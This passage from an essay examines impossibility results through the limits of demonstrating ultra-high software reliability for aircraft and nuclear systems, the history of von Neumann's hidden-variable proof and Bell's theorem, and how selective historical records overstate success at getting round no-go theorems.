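Another approach is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority output. If each version fails once in a million runs, independently of the others, two or more will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. However, Butler and Finelli show in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that engineers can't confirm this independence by testing. Suppose each version fails once per 100,000 hours and two fail together once per ten million hours. A 100-year test would probably produce no joint failures. Engineers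 who then assumed independence would underestimate the risk by a factor of about 300. In an experiment with 27 versions of a program, John Knight and Nancy Leveson found far more joint failures than would occur if the versions failed independently.

Aviation regulators do not require a measured failure rate for software. DO-178, the industry standard that Littlewood and Strigini discuss, said that the available methods of estimating that rate "do not yield results in which confidence can be placed". It instead describes good practice for developing, checking and documenting software. Designers can also make systems easier to assess by keeping them simple, changing trusted designs only a little at a time, and separating critical functions from the rest.

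These practices may well make software safer, but nobody knows whether they reduce the failure rate to one per billion hours. Experience in service doesn't settle it either. Littlewood and Strigini's fleet of 1,000 aircraft would fly roughly 100 million hours in 30 years, by which time the aircraft would be due for retirement. If the fleet had no catastrophic failures in that time, engineers could be 95% confident only that the rate was below about 30 per billion hours, which is thirty times the target.

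Nuclear engineers in Britain reduced the problem by requiring less reliability from the software. Under guidelines from the early 1990s, they were never to assume that safety-critical software fails less than once per 10,000 demands, such as calls to shut down a reactor. Showing with 95% confidence that software is this reliable takes about 30,000 simulated demands without a failure, or about three weeks at one a minute. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) similarly argues that measuring software reliability is possible in at least one meaningful case, though probably not practical in every case.

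A reactor that needs greater protection must then have a separate safety system. If that system failed once per 1,000 demands, independently of the software, the two would fail together once per ten million demands. Someone still has to justify assuming independence, but that may be easier for a computer and a simple mechanical device than for two programs.

Looking back in 2011, Littlewood and Strigini reported that some people had used arguments like theirs to defend the aviation standard. These people reasoned that if nobody could demonstrate a failure rate of one in a billion, regulators were right to certify software without a demonstration. This is the shared-limit reply again, and it doesn't supply the missing confidence. Littlewood and Strigini thought it would be more honest for society to accept limited confidence, keep the system out of use, or openly set a less demanding target,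 which would be a political decision about acceptable risk.

They also denied having set a fixed limit on what engineers can show. For example, faster computers had made much longer simulated tests possible, although this made it more important to know whether the simulation was accurate.

### Hidden variables in quantum mechanics

Quantum mechanics usually predicts only the probabilities of different results. Some physicists hoped to complete it with hidden variables, extra facts about a particle that would determine each result. In 1932 John von Neumann published a proof that this was impossible. Dardashti uses the proof's history to illustrate how hard impossibility theorems can be to interpret.

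Von Neumann assumed that if one measurable quantity is the sum of two others, its hidden value is the sum of theirs. In suitable units, measuring a particle's spin along either of two perpendicular directions always gives 1 or −1. Turning the apparatus to 45 degrees measures the sum of these two quantities, which is always √2 or −√2. But two values that are each 1 or −1 can only add up to 2, 0 or −2, so no hidden values can satisfy the assumption.

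Quantum mechanics requires the averages over many particles to add up, but not the values for a single particle. The three measurements also need different arrangements of the apparatus. Grete Hermann objected in 1935 that von Neumann had assumed something equivalent to his conclusion, but few physicists noticed. In 1952 David Bohm published a working hidden-variable theory, in which particles always have definite positions and a wave guides their motion. It makes the same predictions as ordinary quantum mechanics.

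Physicists continued to disagree about von Neumann's proof after Bohm's theory provided a counterexample in 1952. In 1963, two physicists still described the proof as "rather decisive". John Bell explained in 1966 why it didn't justify the conclusion people had drawn from it, and later called it "foolish". Jeffrey Bub argued in 2010 that Bell had misunderstood von Neumann's claim and that the proof did establish something important.

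Giving up von Neumann's assumption made hidden variables possible, but in Bohm's hidden-variable theory, what happens in one place can immediately affect a particle far away. Bell proved in 1964 that no hidden-variable theory without such influences can match all the predictions of quantum mechanics, given a few other assumptions. Experiments have agreed with quantum mechanics. Physicists replaced a theorem that ruled out less than they thought with one that shows much more clearly what a hidden-variable theory must give up.

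Dardashti concludes that no-go theorems are "(at first) best understood as go theorems", because they show physicists what they could try changing. If every change leads to something worse, physicists gain confidence that the goal is impossible, but they can't know this before trying. He thinks the choice of mathematics deserves particular attention, because experiments rarely show that only one mathematical structure is suitable, and nobody can work through all the alternatives.

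He also warns against confusing similar goals. Bell's theorem rules out replacing quantum mechanics with a theory that has no instant influences, but an ordinary computer can still simulate the same experimental results because its program can use information about both particles.

### What people could afford to give up

The strength of the theorem doesn't explain why some of these fields did better than others. Cohen and Fischer and colleagues gave rigorous proofs, yet people found good substitutes for what the proofs ruled out. The limit on testing software can be proved in two lines of school mathematics, and it left the largest assurance gap.

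| Field | What people gave up | How a failure comes to light | What it usually costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virus detection | Freedom from errors | Someone discovers an infection or false alarm | Time, money or lost files |
| Agreement among computers | A guaranteed decision | The system stops responding | A delay |
| Aircraft software | A demonstrated failure rate | Possibly only in an accident | Lives |
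| Hidden variables | Von Neumann's rule for adding values | Someone finds a counterexample | Years of research |

A bank that uses Paxos gives up a guarantee it can manage without and keeps the one it most needs. Aircraft passengers, by contrast, need the software to be extremely reliable, which the demonstration was supposed to show. Dropping the demonstration makes certification possible but leaves open whether the software is reliable enough. The nuclear guidelines fall between these two cases because they moved part of the burden to equipment that may be easier to assess.

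It also matters whether people can measure how well the substitute works. A few hundred tests give a useful estimate of a 1% miss rate, and 30,000 can support a claim that it fails once in 10,000 uses. When failures are so rare that nobody expects to see one, a bad method can look as good as an excellent one for decades.

Hidden variables are different, because physicists only wanted to know whether such a theory was possible, and one example was enough to show that it was. An aircraft designer might likewise build software that fails less than once in a billion hours, but Littlewood and Strigini point out that the designer wouldn't know it until the software had been in use for a very long time.

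### The projects nobody remembers

Four cases can't show how often people find a way round an impossibility result, especially when the cases are famous. Suppose 100 theorems each block a project, and researchers eventually get round ten of them. If historians write about all ten but only five of the other 90, a reader would find that researchers succeeded in ten of 15 cases, or 67%, when the true rate was 10%.

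Dardashti gives several more examples from physics. One theorem seemed to prevent physicists from simulating certain particles on a grid, until they added an extra dimension to the grid. He suggests that this history could support predicting that people will get round today's no-go theorems too. His main argument doesn't depend on that prediction, since it concerns what a theorem can imply on its own. But the prediction is weak unless somebody also counts the theorems that nobody got round, such as the proof that the circle can't be squared with a ruler and compass. Historians have little to write about in such cases, because people sensibly stopped trying.

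The record may also omit ways around a theorem that nobody found. The three groups who got around the Coleman–Mandula theorem were working on other problems. If they had chosen different ones, physicists might still think the theorem was a good reason to have stopped. The record therefore doesn't give a reliable success rate, and someone facing a new theorem will learn more by examining its assumptions.

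Claims about reliable software have a similar problem, because it is easy to pick out successful systems afterwards. American telephone switches reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that the industry had missed an opportunity to record how well its methods worked. For example, nobody was collecting figures on how often a "proved" property turned out to be false.

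Such records would help, though they would have to be long. Littlewood and Strigini use a standard formula under which someone who starts with no opinion about a method and sees it succeed on all *n* previous projects should give it a probability of (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) of succeeding on the next. Ten successes out of ten give about 92%. Reaching 99.9% would take 998 projects without a failure.
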